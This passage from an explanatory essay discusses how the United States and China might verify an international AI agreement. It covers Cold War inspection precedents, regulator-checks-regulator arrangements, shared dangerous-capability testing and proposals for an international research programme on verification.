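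National rivalry is probably harder to overcome than cost. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* warns that disputes over intent, access and verification could disrupt the U.S.-China talks. Supporters of verification reply that distrust is the reason to build verification tools. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, amodo argues that these tools would let both countries slow AI development without naively trusting each other. Harack and colleagues note that late in the Cold War, new ways to verify missiles helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.

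An AI agreement would need the inspected side's cooperation much earlier than the Cold War arms agreements of the early 1970s did. According to Belfield, the Soviet Union long objected to inspections on its territory, so those agreements relied on satellites and other means that each side controlled. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, and perhaps a data centre, but not the weights inside. Harack and colleagues agree that such methods are of limited use for checking computations.

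States could choose a less intrusive arrangement, in which a national regulator checks the developers and an international body checks the regulator. Harack and colleagues compare this with the rules for civil aviation. This arrangement would protect secrets better, but each country's laboratory would examine its own companies' models. The IAEA can avoid that conflict of interest by sending a state's swipe samples to laboratories in other countries.

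The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, suggests a smaller first step, in which the United States and China would share methods of testing models for dangerous abilities. They could do this through official talks or, for less sensitive subjects, meetings of non-government experts. Each country could then test its own models without giving the other its weights. This might help both find dangers they would otherwise miss, but it would not show either country whether the other had reported its results honestly.

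The methods would still be weak even if governments cooperated. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the verification approaches they studied need years of research and that the science of evaluating models is still young. An article in Lawfare is somewhat more hopeful, arguing that verification is possible but not trivial. Harack and colleagues would combine several imperfect tools, so that one might catch what another missed. This is a good approach when the tools fail for different reasons. Chip records and derivation tests probably would, but two estimates of compute from the same weights might fail for the same reason.

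Krawec recommends starting with an international research programme on verification, perhaps within the Global Partnership on AI at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The programme could develop the missing formal standards without waiting for a treaty. China belongs to neither organisation, so its laboratories would need a separate invitation. Krawec also suggests a new alliance of public and private organisations, which could include both countries from the beginning. Researchers in the alliance could compare derivation tests on open models, so neither government would have to hand over a secret file.
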